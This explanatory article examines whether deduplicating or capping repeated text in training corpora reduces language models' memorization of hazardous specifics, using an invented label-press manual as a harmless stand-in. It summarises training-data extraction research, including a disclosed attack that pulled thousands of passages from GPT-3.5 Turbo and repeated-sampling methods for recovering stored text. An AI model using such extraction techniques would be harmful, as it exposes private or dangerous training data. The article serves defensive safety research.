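# Limiting how often hazardous details appear in training data to prevent memorization

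## Hazardous details, memorization and deduplication defined

Frequency limiting is a proposed safety measure for large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a large collection of text called its training corpus. The more often a passage appears in the corpus, the more reliably the model reproduces it. The proposal is to remove repeated copies of dangerous passages, or to cap their number. The hope is that the model will still learn the surrounding science without storing the exact details. Developers already routinely remove repeated text from their corpora, a step called *deduplication*, partly because models then need fewer training steps, as Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

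A developer may want a model that can tutor a chemistry student, help a biologist design an experiment or find flaws in a company's software, but cannot recite a working procedure for causing mass harm. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worry that information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could let people with only basic technical backgrounds develop them. They add that attempts to delete such information from a finished model can leave some of it behind or damage the model's other abilities.

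The case for limiting hazardous details in training data is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, are consistently enough to undo the existing safeguards on such models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights.

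Removing every text on a dangerous subject is a blunt remedy, and it is difficult because the knowledge is *dual use*, meaning that it serves both legitimate science and misuse. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) says that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keyword searches do not separate them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours filtering overall but acknowledges that it is hard to get right for dual-use information.

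A frequency limit avoids some of that sorting. If it covers all repeated text, nobody has to decide which passages are dangerous. It relies instead on a guess about how models acquire knowledge. A model learns chemistry from a vast number of differently worded textbooks, papers and forum answers, but it may learn an exact recipe from one page that other pages copied. If so, removing many of the copies should reduce its knowledge of the recipe far more than its knowledge of chemistry. The guess could be wrong, since many people may have described the same recipe in their own words.

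### Wording, values and understanding

An invented piece of machine maintenance can stand in for the dangerous procedure. There is no such machine as the Corvane 12.

> The Corvane 12 label press needs monthly care. Switch the press off at the wall, wait for the rollers to stop, and lift the front cover. Wipe the feed tray with a dry cloth and check the belt for cracks. Then set the belt tension to 38 newtons, warm the glue pot to 64 degrees, and run the rollers empty for 7 minutes. Close the cover, wipe off any glue, and write the date on the card inside the door.

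The text is about 100 *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a model reads. The halfway point is just before "Then set".

The *wording* is the exact string, including its punctuation. The *values* are 38 newtons, 64 degrees and 7 minutes, the part of the machine each applies to, and the order of the steps. The *understanding* is what a mechanic would know about any label press, for example that a slack belt slips, cold glue spreads badly, and rollers need a dry run after cleaning. Someone with only the understanding could keep a press going and might guess roughly the right belt tension, but would have no particular reason to choose 38 newtons. In a dangerous field, the values are the *hazardous specifics*, the quantities, settings and sequences that turn general knowledge into instructions a person can carry out.

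Reproducing a manual's settings is different from reproducing its wording, and a model can do either without fully doing the other. The sentence "On my Corvane 12 the belt sits at 38 newtons and the glue at 64 degrees, and I let it idle for seven minutes" reveals every setting but shares almost no text with the manual. A recital of the manual that puts the glue at 46 degrees instead of 64 has nearly all the wording but gives a useless temperature.

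The division follows Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, who list verbatim text, facts, and ideas and algorithms among six kinds of information a model can memorize. (The others are writing styles, statistical properties of the corpus and the goals of safety training.) They note that a model that has stored a passage word for word has also stored the facts in it, at least in a low-level form. They admit that facts and ideas overlap, and an ordered procedure is hard to place in either category. For assessing hazard, a sequence of steps belongs with the values if a competent reader could not work it out from general principles.

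Facts and procedures need separate tests. Hartmann and colleagues describe a fact as a triple, here (Corvane 12, belt tension, 38 newtons). An experimenter supplies the first two items and checks whether the model supplies the third. For a procedure, the experimenter leaves out one step and checks how the model fills it in. A right answer may still come from reasoning rather than memorization. To rule that out, the experimenter would compare the model with another trained on data that never mentions the fact.

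Models may memorize the values before the wording. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reports a finding that models memorize nouns and numbers significantly faster than other parts of speech, probably because these identify a particular text. It also describes *entity-level* memorization, in which a model links a person to a phone number in a sentence that never appeared in the training data. A frequency limit that stops a model from reciting text could still leave such links in place.

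### What "extractable" means

*Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a model reads its corpus. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the *next-token loss* there is

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it).

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.99 adds 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. A passage that occurs ten times adds its terms ten times, so errors on it count ten times as much. General rules make most tokens much easier to predict. For example, a verb is likely after "wait for the rollers to". But the number "64" is arbitrary, so rules can only narrow it to a plausible range, and the model can lower its loss further only by storing the number.

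The usual test for stored wording comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model, given *p*, outputs exactly *s* under greedy decoding, which takes the single most probable token at every step. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given "My phone number is" and outputs "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In their experiments *s* is always 50 tokens long, which averages 25 words in their corpus. For the Corvane procedure, the model is given the first 50 tokens and must output the last 50.

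Later authors often call this property *discoverable* memorization and use *extractable* only for text that someone can draw out without having the training data, as *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) explains. Below, "extractable" has its older meaning.

A single pass-or-fail result for fifty tokens is crude. If the model writes "clean off any glue" where the manual has "wipe off any glue", the passage fails the test even though all three settings are correct. It also fails if the only error is a wrong glue temperature. Someone worried about hazardous specifics would regard these as opposite outcomes.

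Near misses of this kind are common enough to affect measured extraction rates. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, counting a sequence as extracted if the model would produce it at least once in a thousand tries. The share of sequences extracted was 1.42% with exact matching and 2.57% when near-verbatim continuations also counted. Greedy decoding can also miss memorized text because it produces only one output, while repeated sampling produces many. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model's greedy continuation was slightly off, although sampling would have produced the exact text about one time in seven.

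Models also reproduce more of their training text when the prompt is longer. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards repeated text, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A passage that the model can't complete from a short prompt may therefore still be stored in it.

Errors in the other direction occur when a capable model predicts text it has not memorized. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% on text it could not have memorized, so prediction accounted for about a quarter of the apparent recall. At 50 tokens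 the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. They conclude that a claim of memorization needs a matched comparison with unseen text, and they would call a passage "extractable" only if it also appears within a realistic number of queries. They stress that failure to meet the standard is not evidence that the model lacks the passage.

Fifty tokens is a sensible length for testing memorization of wording, but the result carries over poorly to values such as "38 newtons", which is about three tokens long. A model with a good grasp of small machines might produce that number, or one close to it, without ever having seen the manual. To show that the model had memorized the number, an experimenter would have to ask the same question about comparable presses whose manuals were not in the corpus.

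### How developers find duplicates

A frequency limit depends on what counts as another copy. The simplest way to find copies is *hashing*. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint that is the same for identical documents, and a program looks for repeated fingerprints. One extra comma changes the fingerprint, so the program misses the copy. Some corpus builders have hashed smaller pieces of text. For C4, a large web corpus, they hashed paragraphs. For RealNews, a collection of news articles, they hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, so two articles with the same opening counted as duplicates even if the rest differed. Such methods miss many duplicates, and Lee and colleagues still found one 61-word sequence 61,036 times in C4.

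Lee and colleagues used a *suffix array* to find repeated passages in documents that otherwise differ. They joined the whole corpus into one long sequence and listed every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end, in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana, which gives the starting positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The two suffixes that begin with "ana" are next to each other. Sorting groups the suffixes that begin with any repeated passage in the same way, so one scan down the list, comparing neighbours, finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues counted any run of at least 50 identical tokens as a duplicate and deleted it from one of the two places.

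Because of the threshold, the program may remove only part of a repeated short procedure. Suppose a second manual prints "38 N" where the first has "38 newtons". The two versions match for roughly the first 55 tokens, and the program deletes that stretch from one of them. The remaining 40 or so tokens fall below the threshold and stay. This removes the dusting instructions from that copy but leaves two of the three settings, the glue temperature and running time.

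*MinHash* compares whole documents by their overlap. Lee and colleagues reduced each document to its set of 5-grams, all the runs of five consecutive tokens, and estimated the *Jaccard index* of each pair: the number of 5-grams that both documents contain, divided by the number that occur in either. Calculating this directly for every pair in a web corpus would take far too long. MinHash therefore hashes the 5-grams and keeps only the smallest results as a signature, and the signatures of similar documents agree in many places. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, a pair with Jaccard index *s* becomes a candidate with probability

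1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

A candidate pair then counts as a duplicate if its edit similarity exceeds 0.8. Edit similarity is calculated by dividing the number of token edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from one.

Two documents that contain only the Corvane procedure have 96 5-grams each. If one setting differs, five 5-grams in each document change, so the pair shares 91 of 101 distinct 5-grams. That makes *s* 0.90, and the pair almost always becomes a candidate. If all three settings differ, *s* drops to 81/111, or 0.73, and the chance of becoming a candidate drops to about 56%, though edit similarity is still 0.97. A manual with three different settings can thus count as a copy of the original, while a procedure shared by two long, otherwise unrelated pages will usually go undetected.

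Comparing *embeddings* does not require duplicates to share text. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a document, and documents with similar meanings get similar lists. *FOLD* (2026), which presents a faster way to find near-duplicates by their 5-gram-style overlap, treats this *semantic* deduplication as a complement to its own method, with a different target. Semantic deduplication could count a reworded Corvane procedure as a duplicate. It could also count the care instructions for a different press with different settings, depending on how much similarity the developer requires.

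In practice, developers combine methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that applies document hashing, then MinHash, then suffix arrays. Hashing left 12.7 billion documents, and the next two stages reduced that to 9.7 billion. The suffix-array stage also targets the short fragments that simple deletion would leave between removed passages. To keep the MinHash stage manageable, the developers split the corpus into 32 parts and processed each separately. Near-duplicates in different parts were not compared at that stage, so as many as 32 versions of a widely copied document could remain after it.

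### Ways to limit frequency, and how to count it

Deduplication is one of several controls, and they act on different quantities.

- **Keep one copy.** This is ordinary deduplication.
- **Cap at *k* copies.** The developer tolerates some repetition, say up to five copies, and deletes the rest.
- **Sample less often.** The copies stay in the corpus, but the training run draws on their source at a reduced rate. The reverse, *upsampling*, is common for sources that developers trust.
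- **Dilute.** The developer adds other text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, recommend this because they found that memorization depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the size of the corpus.
- **Place early in training.** They recommend this too, since a model can forget sensitive text that it stops seeing.
- **Remove altogether.** This is data filtering, a cap of zero. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained models this way, with some success.

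What the model experiences is the *exposure count*, which is larger than the number of copies whenever training repeats or favours a source:

exposures = copies × passes over the data × upsampling factor.

Suppose three manuals contain the Corvane procedure word for word, the training run makes four passes over the corpus, and the developer samples technical manuals at twice their natural rate. The model trains on the procedure 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 times. Deduplication to a single copy reduces this to 8. Reducing it to one would also require dropping the extra passes and the upsampling, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that deduplication conflicts with the habit of training longer on trustworthy sources. If only one of the three manuals is upsampled, the total before deduplication is (2 + 1 + 1) × 4 = 16.

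Upsampling can also come at an awkward time. O'Brien and colleagues ended their training runs with a 50-billion-token phase in which they upsampled instructive and domain-specific text. A technical manual upsampled in that phase gets its extra weight at the end of training, the opposite of early placement.

Dilution keeps the 24 exposures but increases the amount of other training data, so that, for example, the same 2,400 tokens of Corvane procedure appear in a run of 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The count of 24 is only as accurate as the search that produced it. A search for exact copies would miss a fourth manual that prints "38 N", even though that manual exposes the model to the same settings another eight times.

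## Recall in research models, with and without deduplication

Researchers first measured how recall depends on exposure by studying models whose training data they could search. Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2023, and most of the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The basic figures on copies and recall still come from these studies.

### More copies, larger models

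Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte corpus the models had trained on. Very few passages occur hundreds of times, so a random sample would have contained almost none of them. The team therefore sorted passages into narrow bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each band at each of ten lengths, for a total of about 500,000. They ran the 50-token test on each passage, using the rest of the passage as the prompt.

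Each tenfold increase in the number of copies raised recall by about the same number of percentage points (a log-linear relationship). Cutting copies from 20 to 2 therefore lowers recall by about as many points as cutting them from 200 to 20, but takes 18 deletions instead of 180. Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but they did complete some, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that deduplication would not fully prevent leakage.

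Model size had a similar effect, with a tenfold larger model completing 19 percentage points more of the sample. The sample was weighted towards repeated text, so this figure indicates a trend but doesn't measure how much of the Pile a model stores. In a uniform random sample of 1,000-token passages, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% and the 125-million-parameter model 4%.

A larger model may memorize text from a number of copies that is harmless in a small one, which makes it hard to choose a cap by experiment. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) examined this in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile in the same order. Of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had memorized only 55%. A developer who tested a cap on the smaller model would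 overlook nearly half of what the larger one memorized. Checking the large model early was no better, since about a sixth of the way through training it had memorized only half of the already-seen sequences that it would have memorized by the end.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models complete more passages simply because they are better at predicting text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family of similar size that OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web pages. If skill at prediction explained the results, GPT-2 should have done about as well. It completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did not improve the way larger versions of GPT-Neo did. Most of what GPT-2 completed was number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Some was well-known text that both training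 sets probably contain, such as Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex, so the 6% may overstate what prediction alone can do.

The test also undercounts recall when several passages share an opening and then diverge, because only the continuation in the copy that the researchers sampled counts as correct. For passages with 100 copies, the model's output matched that continuation 15.8% of the time but appeared somewhere in the corpus 32.6% of the time. If several manuals open with the same cleaning instructions for the Corvane 12 and then give different settings, a model could reproduce one manual's settings exactly and still fail the test on another's.

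### Output without a prompt

Carlini and colleagues gave the model the beginning of each passage, whereas Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models produce training text without a prompt. They generated large amounts of text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character stretch of training data appeared. The models produced passages that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages that occurred once. If the models had drawn passages at random from the corpus, the difference would have been only tenfold. The models hardly ever regenerated passages that occurred once.

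If regeneration grows as a power of the number of copies, the exponent must be about 3, since 10³ = 1,000. Reducing a passage from 10 copies to 3 would then divide its regeneration by

(10 / 3)³ ≈ 37.

Reducing the three Corvane manuals to one would lower regeneration 27-fold. By this estimate, even a loose cap removes nearly all unprompted recitation. For the model that samples at random, the same reduction would lower regeneration only 3.3-fold.

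Other figures from Kandpal and colleagues suggest a smaller benefit. In one 117-million-parameter model, doubling the passes over the data roughly tripled regeneration, whatever the number of copies. Under the cube rule, doubling the copies multiplies regeneration by eight. If copies and passes are interchangeable, as assumed in the exposure count, the two factors should be equal. If regeneration triples with each doubling of exposures, the exponent is 1.58, and cutting exposures from 10 to 3 would lower regeneration only about 7-fold.

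One likely reason for the disagreement is that the 7-fold estimate comes from showing the model the same passages again in an extra pass, whereas the thousandfold figure compares passages that people copied ten times with different passages that nobody copied. The copied and uncopied passages may differ in many ways besides how often they appear. The 7-fold estimate is also imperfect, because an extra pass trains the model further on everything else.

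The 37-fold figure also assumes that the exponent stays constant between one copy and ten. It applies to unprompted output, whereas someone who has the first half of a procedure and wants the rest is in the situation that Carlini and colleagues tested.

### Models trained with and without the duplicates

Lee and colleagues tested deduplication by training three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 web corpus, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. They then generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each model and counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that occurred in the training data.

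After one pass over the data, 1.926% of the original model's tokens were copied, compared with 0.189% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.138% for the model trained without repeated strings. Lee and colleagues summarize this as a tenfold reduction. A second pass raised the deduplicated models' rates to 0.264% and 0.168%, while the original model's rate fell to 1.571%. This reduced the benefit of deduplication. The model trained without near-duplicate documents now copied about one-sixth as much as the original, up from about one-tenth after the first pass.

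Kandpal et al. and Carlini et al. later tested models from the same training runs and found quite different reductions. The table compares the original model with the one trained without repeated strings, using the two-pass figures for Lee et al.

| Researchers | What they counted | Original C4 | Deduplicated C4 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Share of unprompted tokens inside a copied run of 50 | 1.571% | 0.168% | 9 times |
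| Kandpal and colleagues | Different 400-character training passages in a million unprompted samples | 1,427,212 | 68,090 | 21 times |
| Carlini and colleagues | Share of passages completed exactly from a prompt, for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3 times |

Since the training runs were the same, the differences must come mainly from the measurements. Lee and colleagues counted tokens, so a slogan the model wrote a thousand times counted a thousand times. Kandpal and colleagues counted each passage once, however often it appeared, and required a longer match. Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with the real opening of a passage, which can bring out text the model would almost never begin by itself. Their figure also leaves out the most heavily copied passages.

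The threefold figure is probably the most relevant of the three for hazardous details, because a dangerous procedure is less likely than a cookie notice to have thousands of copies, and a person looking for it may well know how it begins. Some of the remaining 1.2% could be simple text that any competent model would complete, as GPT-2 did in the earlier control. The rest would be passages the model memorized even though the developer had deleted their exact copies.

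Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies in the original corpus. Passages with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those in any group with fewer copies. They suspect that near-copies had survived the deduplication. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern with 32-token prompts. The original model came close to the true continuation of duplicated passages more than 40% of the time, and the deduplicated models still copied those passages more often than unique ones.

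Unprompted copying fell 21-fold, but heavily copied text stayed easy to extract with a prompt. One possible explanation is that a model without a prompt has to produce the start of a passage before it can continue it. Deduplication may make the model much less likely to produce that start without removing its ability to continue the passage.

Deduplication had a much smaller effect on the Pythia models. Biderman and colleagues counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The original 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, and the version trained on deduplicated data had memorized only a slightly smaller share. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the length of training offset the benefit. Both versions trained on the same number of sequences, but the deduplicated corpus was smaller, so the model trained on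 it went through it about one and a half times.

A developer who deletes duplicates but keeps the same training budget can easily end up filling the gap with another pass over the remaining documents. The model would then train on each of them more often, and would be more likely to memorize a hazardous page that never had a duplicate than if the duplicates had been left in. To avoid this, the developer could add new text or train for less time.

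Deduplication appears to help most in the weakest comparison, which is between models trained on different corpora. Carlini and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT models, which were trained on a deduplicated corpus that partly overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters recalled a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, despite being over 500 times larger. Careful deduplication or differences between the two corpora might explain this, but the researchers could not tell which without access to OPT's training data.

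### Text with only one copy

A frequency limit can't go below one copy without removing the passage altogether, so its value depends on how often one copy is enough for a model to memorize the passage.

Most memorized text appears many times in the training data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts the text that Pythia models memorized into three groups: *recitation* of heavily duplicated passages, *reconstruction* of passages that follow a simple template, and *recollection* of the rest. Recitation was the majority at every model size and training stage the study examined. A perfect frequency limit would affect that majority but not the recollected text.

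In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tested recall in two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They used deduplicated training data and kept only passages that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their original length, which excluded lists, templates and other repetitive text. They gave each model 32 tokens from a passage and counted how many token edits would turn its output into the true 64-token continuation.

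The models memorized only a small fraction of these passages, but most of those persisted through the later training that the researchers examined, even though the passages did not appear in it again. Some passages seemed absent at one checkpoint, where the output needed more than 50 edits to match the original, but at a later checkpoint it needed no more than 10. Small random changes to the model's parameters also revealed these passages, but had no such effect on passages that were never in its training data. Duan and colleagues call such passages *latent* memories.

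A developer who prompts the finished model and sees no recitation could therefore miss a stored passage. Repeated sampling did not reliably reveal latent memories either. However, the model's loss was much lower on them than on passages it had not memorized, and developers can measure this loss directly.

The printed examples leave some doubt about whether one exposure was enough. One is a stock notice from a bot in Ubuntu chat rooms, and another is a product disclaimer from a personal website. Such text circulates in many slightly different versions. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis after removing any passage that shared 30 consecutive tokens with another, but a reworded notice could pass that filter.

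*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether models memorize sequences they have seen only once. It examines rarely copied sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model appeared to have memorized, and identifies four patterns that can make it look as if a model memorized a sequence from a single exposure. In these cases, the model had probably predicted some of the tokens rather than recalled them. The paper also reports experiments in which models saw new sequences once, and concludes that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence that way under normal pretraining conditions. Much larger models might behave differently.

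Another way to separate memory from prediction is to ask how well the model would have done without the document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the *counterfactual memorization* of a document *x* as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x,

where accuracy is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. They trained 400 small models for each of three corpora, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any document, about 100 of the models had seen it and 300 had not.

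A recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 58 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. Like the Corvane procedure, the recipe is full of exact quantities that can't be guessed from general knowledge. A formulaic notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because models could learn the formula from many similar notices.

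Among documents with near-duplicates, counterfactual memorization fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. This is consistent with the other studies, because when a document has many copies, models trained without one copy have usually trained on another and predict the document almost as well as models trained with that copy. A developer therefore gains little by deleting one copy of a widely copied procedure.

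Each of these models made 60 passes over its data, so it trained on a document with one copy 60 times. The scores show that a model can memorize a document that has only one copy in the data, but not that it can do so after one pass. The number of passes mattered a good deal, and memorization rose steadily during training.

A version of the comparison that needs less compute uses a model trained further on certain data and a reference model without that training. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* applied it to recent code models, including OLMo 3. Depending on the set-up, the further training caused near-verbatim memorization of 0.3% to 1.0% of samples. The reference models also reproduced many samples. Their training data may have contained nearly identical code, or the code may have been predictable boilerplate.

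Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, propose that interference between training steps explains why models retain some rare text but need repetition to retain other text. Every step changes the model's parameters, and a change that helps with one passage can make another harder to recall. The researchers simulated such steps at saved checkpoints of Pythia models. For memorized passages with more than five copies, training on other text tended to undo the memory, so the model needed further copies to restore it. Training on other text had almost no effect, on average, on memorized passages with five copies or fewer.

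If this is right, a cap would reduce memorization of often-copied passages by limiting the repetitions that maintain it, but would do little about rare passages that stay memorized without repetition. The evidence is still thin, with 32 passages in each group. Eichin and colleagues also could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences they drew from a published list of memorized text, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Exact-match counts from different laboratories may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to training data.

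### Frequent text is often simple text

Recall depends on more than the number of copies. Duan and colleagues found that models need fewer repetitions to memorize text that compresses easily. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that *redundancy*, or how well one part of a text can be predicted from the rest, also affects recall. They report that about 79% of the memorized samples in their Pythia experiments were "low-redundancy".

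The direction of this finding is uncertain. If "redundancy" has its usual meaning, the result would mean that models recall dense, unpredictable text more readily, but the paper's mathematics suggests the opposite. Its printed formula gives *higher* redundancy to more varied text and can only produce values between 1 and 2, yet the reported averages run from 4.15 to 4.45. Those averages would fit plain entropy, a measure of variety that cannot exceed 5 bits for a 32-token prompt. If the researchers used entropy, their "low-redundancy" samples were the repetitive ones, and the result agrees with that of Duan and colleagues.

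Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also found that repetition barely affected samples that a model had already memorized. Going from 0 to 60 repetitions raised the samples' average score only from 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers had first sorted the samples by score, and a group that starts near the maximum has almost no room to rise, so this result is not evidence against frequency limits.

Models usually recall a passage more easily when the training data contains more copies of it, but simple text can reverse this pattern. Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a family of models that learn by filling in missing words, and found that passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to recall than passages with 159 to 196. The group with fewer copies consisted mostly of blank space.

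Individual passages from the Pile show the same thing. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model could complete some code that occurred only twice, because the code followed an obvious sequence, but it failed to complete a passage about renting dumpsters that occurred 5,652 times. The corpus contained many slightly different pages about dumpsters, and the model wrote a plausible list of questions for customers instead of the exact one.

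Much of the most frequently copied text is boilerplate, such as licences, cookie notices, error messages and automatically generated pages. Comparing frequent with rare text therefore partly means comparing simple with complicated text. A procedure with arbitrary settings is complicated, so a model might need more copies to memorize it than the average curve suggests. If so, the studies overstate the risk for such procedures at any given number of copies.

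A passage with ten exact copies in the training data probably has several unnoticed near-copies too, and the model learns from all of them. In the curves, their combined effect appears as the effect of the ten exact copies alone, so deleting nine of those could lower recall less than the curves predict. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes repetition as one of the clearest predictors of memorization, but lists near-duplicates, predictability and the available context among the reasons recall is hard to attribute to any one cause.

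To isolate the effect of frequency, an experimenter has to write new passages, insert a randomly chosen number of copies of each into the training data, and train a model on that data.

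## Extraction from released and commercial models

Companies rarely publish their models' training data, so outsiders usually cannot count how often a passage occurs in it. Researchers instead generate a large amount of text with a model and search for long stretches of that text in documents that predate the model. This can show how much the model has memorized, but it seldom shows how many times a passage had to appear in the training data to be memorized.

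### Open models and ChatGPT in 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and counted the distinct 50-token strings that also occurred in training corpora. The counts ranged from 365,479 to 2,899,995 per model. An earlier study of GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 memorized examples, largely because the researchers had to check each one by hand with a search engine.

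Nasr and colleagues checked the output of models with secret training data against nine terabytes of public web text. Copied strings made up 0.79% of the output of Meta's LLaMA 65B, 0.52% for Mistral 7B and 0.07% for the similarly sized Falcon 7B. The OPT models also copied little. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether deduplication or a different corpus explained this. Nasr and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that OPT trained for a relatively short time.

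They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In ordinary use, only 0.02% of its output was copied text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for $200, using an attack that they disclosed to OpenAI before publishing. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters. Some of the recovered text consisted of random identifiers, including a bitcoin address. Like the arbitrary settings in the Corvane manual, these identifiers could not have been worked out from general knowledge.

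The usual test for memorization gives a model the true opening of a passage and checks whether it completes the rest. When the researchers ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 passages that it had already produced, it completed only 3.5% of them. A sibling model with less chat training completed 75%. After chat training, a model can fail to recite text that it still stores, so a developer who wants to know whether a frequency limit worked should test the model before that training.

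The survey included two sizes of Pythia, each with and without deduplicated training data. The last column shows the estimated number of distinct strings each model would eventually produce, based on how often the strings already found recurred.

| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct strings found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
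| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that deduplication lowered the total number of memorized strings only slightly and raised the rate at which the models emit training text. Even "slightly" may overstate the drop, since the estimated total fell by 5% for the smaller model and by 190 strings out of 6.8 million for the larger one, while the number of strings found rose for both. The estimates are also rough. For GPT-Neo 6B, generating 500 times as much text turned up nearly ten times the estimated total.

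Lee and colleagues found that deduplication reduced copying roughly tenfold, so it can work better than it did for Pythia. Nasr and colleagues blame the coarseness of Pythia's deduplication. The deduplicated models also trained for an extra half pass over their smaller corpus, which may have contributed, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Readers can infer little about memorization from a developer's statement that it deduplicated its data unless the developer also gives the method and the number of passes.

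### One attempt or many

The 50-token test in the previous section gives the model one attempt, with greedy decoding. Users can ask again, and most products choose tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) replaced the pass-or-fail result with the probability *q* that the model produces the exact continuation in one attempt. Researchers can calculate *q* in a single pass over the passage, without generating anything, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn.

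The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of success, the number of attempts must be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

If *q* is 0.01, this gives 298.1, so 299 attempts are enough. If *q* is 0.001, it takes 2,995. For small *q*, the answer is close to 3/*q*. At 50 tokens each, 2,995 attempts come to about 150,000 tokens. That output would cost 30 cents at the price OpenAI charged for one of its models in 2023, $0.002 per 1,000 output tokens.

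A passage that greedy decoding fails to recover may still be easy to extract by random sampling. In an example Hayes and colleagues give from Pythia 12B, each of the first 36 tokens of the continuation was the model's most likely next token, but the 37th was the second most likely. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model produced all 50 tokens correctly 16.2% of the time, so 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of extracting the passage at least once.

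The same thing could happen with one setting in the Corvane procedure. Suppose a model gives a probability of nearly 1 to every correct token except the glue temperature, where it gives 0.6 to "65" and 0.3 to the correct value, "64". Greedy decoding writes 65 every time, so the passage counts as not extractable. Nine random attempts have a 96% chance of including the correct version, but 65 will turn up about twice as often as 64, and a person without the manual can't tell which is right.

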